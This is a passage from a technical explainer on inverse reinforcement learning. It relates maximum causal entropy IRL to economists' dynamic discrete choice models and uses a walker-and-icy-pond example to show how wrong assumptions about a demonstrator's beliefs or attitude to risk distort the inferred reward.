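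Economists reached the same recursion without maximising entropy. John Rust's 1987 study of bus engine replacement extended Daniel McFadden's model of one-off choices to sequences of choices, now called dynamic discrete choice. The agent in this model always takes the best action, but knows something the observer doesn't: a private shock ε(a) to the reward of each action, such as the walker's mood that morning. Rawat and Rust set out three assumptions about the shocks:

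- The shocks are additive, so the agent's reward is r(s,a) + ε(a).
- The shocks are conditionally independent. Given the current state, they don't depend on earlier shocks, and they affect the next state only through the action.
- Each shock is an independent draw from an extreme-value (Gumbel) distribution with mean 0 and scale σ, so P(ε ≤ x) = exp(−exp(−x/σ − κ)), where κ is about 0.577.

Let Q(s,a) be the value of an action without today's shock. The agent picks the action with the largest Q(s,a) + ε(a). The probability that all these sums are below x is

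∏ₐ exp(−exp(−(x − Q(s,a))/σ − κ)) = exp(−exp(−(x − V(s))/σ − κ))

where V(s) = σ log Σₐ exp(Q(s,a)/σ). The largest sum therefore has a Gumbel distribution too, with mean V(s). Because of conditional independence, V(s′) is also the expected value of reaching s′ before the next shocks arrive, which gives the first line of the recursion.

To find the choice probabilities, take the density of action a's sum at x and multiply it by the probability that every other sum is below x. The product is exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/σ) times the density of the largest sum at x. Integrating over x gives

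π(a|s) = exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/σ)

which is the soft-optimal policy when σ = 1.

The calculation also explains the entropy bonus. The factor in front of the density doesn't depend on x, so the largest sum has mean V(s) whichever action produces it. The average shock to a chosen action is therefore V(s) − Q(s,a), which equals −σ log π(a|s). Averaging this over actions gives σ times the entropy of the choice. Suppose a walker has two equally good paths and σ = 1. The shock to each path averages zero, but the shock to the chosen path averages 0.69, because the walker takes whichever path is more appealing that day.

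| Dynamic discrete choice | MCE IRL |
|---|---|
| Conditional choice probability | Soft-optimal policy |
| Expected value before the shocks arrive | Soft value V(s) |
| Average shock to the chosen action | Entropy bonus |
| Scale of the shocks, σ | Temperature, or weight on entropy |
| Partial likelihood of the choices | Causal log-likelihood |
| Rational expectations | The demonstrator knows T |

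Rawat and Rust call the last two assumptions about the shocks restrictive and explain that economists use them largely to simplify computation. For example, if a walker avoids the field all week because of a bull, one day's shock predicts the next, which violates conditional independence.

### Ignorance, private information or error

The model's randomness can be interpreted in at least three ways. On Jaynes's view of probability, it describes the observer's ignorance, and the demonstrator may be following a fixed rule that the observer hasn't worked out. In Rust's model, it comes from information that the demonstrator has and the observer doesn't. For Gleave and Toyer, the entropy bonus lets the model treat suboptimal actions as random mistakes.

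These interpretations differ about how much the demonstrator would lose from a change. Suppose the ice has melted, the woods and the field are equally good, and each minute of walking reduces reward by log(2)/5. Closing the field lowers the soft value at the gate by log 2, which is equivalent to five extra minutes of walking per trip. In Rust's model the walker loses this much, because they can no longer choose whichever path is nicer that day. If the variation in the walker's choices was error, the walker loses nothing. If it only reflected the observer's ignorance, the five minutes don't measure the walker's welfare.

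The error interpretation also fits the recursion poorly, because future randomness raises the soft value, whereas a person who expects to make mistakes would count them as a loss. Bayesian IRL, which Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir introduced in 2007, uses optimal values instead of soft ones, and Rawat and Rust classify it as a model of optimisation error.

Confusing the two kinds of demonstrator can reverse the inferred preference. On the earlier road map, a driver who chooses noisily based on the optimal values takes the right-hand route 48% of the time and each of the others 26%. An observer using MCE IRL would conclude that the right-hand route is 0.59 better than either of the others, although it is actually 0.1 worse.

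### The unit of reward

Doubling both r and σ doubles Q and V and leaves every choice probability unchanged. Behaviour therefore determines only the ratio of reward r to temperature σ, and fixing σ at 1 sets the unit of reward. In Rust's model, the private shocks then have a standard deviation of about 1.28 units.

Suppose the fitted penalty per minute is 0.14 for one walker and 0.07 for another. The second walker may care half as much about time, or care equally and have shocks twice as large. We can't tell which from their choices. Ratios for a single walker, such as the number of minutes a soaking is worth, don't depend on the size of the shocks.

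Those ratios depend on the temperature being the same in every state. In the worked run at the pond, a soaking was as bad as a delay of about 16.6 minutes. If the cold makes the walker more erratic in the water, so that σ is 2 there and 1 at the gate, then wading four times in five implies a delay penalty of 2.77 per ten minutes instead of 1.39. The choices at the gate then imply a soaking penalty of 8.07, equivalent to a delay of about 29 minutes, even though the behaviour is the same.

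### Wrong beliefs and attitudes to risk

To see what happens when the other assumptions fail, suppose the penalty per minute is still log(2)/5. Each path takes 20 minutes and a dry crossing takes 10. A walker who falls in can only wade, and the fall is as bad as L extra minutes, including the wading time. In midwinter the ice always holds, and the walker crosses on two-thirds of trips, from which the penalty per minute can be inferred. In March the ice breaks one time in five, and the walker crosses on half of all trips.

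The March walker takes the ice twice as often as either path, so crossing must seem 5 minutes better. A dry crossing saves 10 minutes, so the risk of a fall must offset 5 of them. An observer using MCE IRL sets 0.2L = 5 and infers that L = 25.

But suppose the walker thinks the ice breaks only one time in ten. Then 0.1L = 5, and the true loss is 50 minutes. The observer knows how often the ice breaks but is mistaken about what the walker believes, and so underestimates the loss by half. A record of falls can't correct this, because it shows only how often the ice breaks, not how often the walker expected it to.

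Alternatively, the walker may know the risk but dislike it. With exponential utility, a risk q of losing L minutes is as bad as a certain loss of

(1/θ) log(1 − q + q exp(θL))

minutes, where θ is positive for someone who avoids risk and negative for someone who seeks it, like the agent implied by the dynamics-weighted formula. If θ is log(2)/5, the March risk counts for 5 minutes when L is 12.9. If θ is −0.021, it does so when L is 32.9.

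The table compares four walkers in two new situations. In one, the ice breaks half the time and a sign at the gate gives the correct risk. In the other, the walker chooses between a path and a ford that is 25 minutes quicker but always causes a soaking as bad as a fall.

| Walker | Loss from a fall, in minutes | Crosses in March | Crosses when the ice breaks half the time | Takes the ford |
|---|---|---|---|---|
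| Correct beliefs, neutral towards risk | 25 | 50% | 26% | 50% |
| Expects one break in ten in March | 50 | 50% | 6% | 3% |
| Avoids risk | 12.9 | 50% | 36% | 84% |
| Seeks risk | 32.9 | 50% | 23% | 25% |

The observer would predict the first row for all four. The walker who avoids risk crosses the thinner ice more often than predicted. Using MCE IRL, the observer attributes this walker's caution to a large loss from falling, and expects the penalty for risk to grow in proportion to the probability of a fall. But for this walker, the risk can never count for more than the 12.9 minutes that would be lost in a certain fall.

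The March data can't distinguish between the four walkers, and data from a single environment may not reveal wrong assumptions about the demonstrator. Any policy that gives every action a positive probability can be explained by some reward, so the model may fit perfectly even if the demonstrator has false beliefs or an unusual attitude to risk. With 10 states and 5 actions, the policy has 40 independent numbers, while the rewards, beliefs and discount factor together have 501.

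The observer can learn L from the ford, because a certain soaking involves neither a forecast nor a risk. Once the observer knows L, the March choices show how much weight the walker gives to the chance of a fall. If a sign then announces the risk and the walker believes it, the observer can tell whether that weight came from a mistaken forecast or an attitude to risk. Varying the risk without announcing it may not be enough. A risk-neutral walker with a loss of 50 minutes who always expects half the true risk makes the same choices, at every level of risk, as one with a loss of 25 minutes who forecasts accurately.

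### How much error the theorems allow

Skalse and Abate (2022) ask when an observer with the wrong model of behaviour still infers a reward that ranks all policies correctly. For MCE IRL, they prove that a wrong weight on entropy never affects the ranking, while any other error in the assumed model makes the ranking wrong for at least some true rewards. The result for entropy agrees with the point about units, since a wrong σ only rescales the inferred reward.

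Skalse and Abate also consider a weaker requirement, that the inferred reward only has the right optimal policies. The model based on optimal values then works for any demonstrator who gives every action a positive probability and the best actions the highest. This result doesn't cover MCE IRL, because a soft-optimal agent may favour a worse turning that leads to more routes. They find MCE IRL less robust than the optimal-value model but more robust than strict optimality, which tolerates no error.

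These results treat a slightly wrong ranking and a completely wrong one alike. The 2022 paper suggested that small errors in the discount factor or the transition probabilities would presumably lead to similar rankings. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, tested this idea using their distance between rewards. They found that no such guarantee holds when the reward is unrestricted:

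| Error in the assumed model | Distance from the true reward |
|---|---|
| Wrong weight on entropy | Always 0 |
| Wrong discount factor, by any amount | No guarantee below 0.5 |
| Wrong transition probabilities, by any amount | No guarantee below 0.5 |
| Any small change in the action probabilities | No guarantee below 1 |

A distance of 1 means the rewards rank policies in opposite orders, and 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees between the normalised rewards. The paper describes 0.5 as nearly orthogonal, but a right angle gives 0.71. The result for the discount factor requires an environment where actions affect what happens next. The result for transition probabilities covers false beliefs like the March walker's, because it concerns the difference between the probabilities the demonstrator used and those the observer assumes.

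The last row is less serious than it sounds. Suppose one walker takes the woods on 50.1% of dry trips and another on 49.9%. Their policies are almost the same, but the first prefers the woods and the second prefers the field, so their rewards are at distance 1. Cases like this are enough to rule out a guarantee. But each preference is worth only 0.004 units of reward, or about two seconds of walking, so acting on the wrong one would do the walker very little harm.

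Errors in the discount factor and transition probabilities can do more damage, because the preferences they distort may be strong. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the possible rewards could remove the worst cases, as long as the true reward is still allowed. For example, if only one transition earns a reward, the discount factor doesn't affect which policies are optimal. At the pond, the observer considered only minutes and falls, so the false belief halved the inferred loss from a fall but couldn't turn it into a gain.

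The theorems describe what can go wrong for some reward, but they don't establish how often it does. Skalse and Abate report that a 2021 empirical study by Chan and colleagues, which used many models from behavioural psychology, found large errors in the inferred reward when the assumed model was wrong. The errors shrank as the model improved, which is a reason to model demonstrators more accurately even if no model is exact.

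### Modelling the demonstrator more closely

An observer who knows the reward can instead infer the demonstrator's beliefs. Rawat and Rust describe a 2025 study in which Axel Anderson, Rust and colleagues examined where professional tennis players choose to serve. The researchers assumed that a server gets a reward of 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it, and they restricted the form the players' beliefs could take. They attributed the players' suboptimal serving to distorted beliefs about how serve choices affected the chances of winning.

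Estimating the reward and the beliefs together is harder. The March data determine only the product of the expected risk and L, so a break rate of one in ten with a loss of 50 minutes fits as well as a rate of one in five with a loss of 25 minutes. *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning* estimates both the reward and the beliefs, using a prior on how accurate the demonstrator's beliefs are. When the data determine only the product, the separate estimates depend on that prior.

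Preferring simple explanations doesn't solve the problem either. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in 2018 that a learner that infers a reward and a model of behaviour together from the same data, and favours the simplest combination, will always face degenerate solutions. For instance, an agent that maximises a reward behaves identically to one that minimises its negative, and the two descriptions are about equally complex.

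Estimating a demonstrator's attitude to risk raises a similar difficulty. Skalse and Abate cite 2018 work by Singh and colleagues on IRL for demonstrators with different forms of risk sensitivity. In *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Zhao and Wu (2026) treated the reward as random and compared whole distributions of returns instead of averages. Their method searches for rewards under which the demonstrator is at least as likely as the learner to exceed any given return.

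However, they choose the learner's measure of risk in advance instead of inferring it from the demonstrator. Their default is the average of the worst 5% of outcomes. If the March walker used that measure, ice that breaks one time in five would count as a certain fall, and the same choices would imply a loss of 5 minutes instead of 25. This walker would cross just as often if the ice broke half the time. The chosen measure therefore affects the inferred reward and the predictions, and only data from several levels of risk could test it.

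Kim and colleagues, in their 2026 paper on imperfect demonstrators, limit each demonstrator's shortfall whatever its cause, so they don't need to model the errors. Crossing takes the equivalent of 10 + 0.2L minutes. If the March walker loses at most 2.5 minutes per trip on average, L must be between 25 and 75. If a second walker with the same reward crosses on nine trips in ten and loses at most 1 minute per trip on average, the range narrows to between 25 and about 56.

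That range includes the true loss for both the accurate walker and the one who underestimated the risk. But the walker who avoids risk loses 3.7 minutes per trip by the same standard, so a limit of 2.5 would wrongly exclude the true loss of 12.9. The method depends on these limits just as MCE IRL depends on its model of how the demonstrator chooses.

Kim and colleagues prove that the remaining rewards agree closely with the optimal behaviour if some mixture of the demonstrators comes close to it and the corresponding limits are small. They also construct data for which this guarantee is almost perfect, but a MaxEnt method with a separate temperature for each demonstrator still has a fixed error. Maximizing the likelihood tends to assign high rewards to whatever demonstrators do often, and adjusting each one's temperature doesn't always correct this when they share a mistake.
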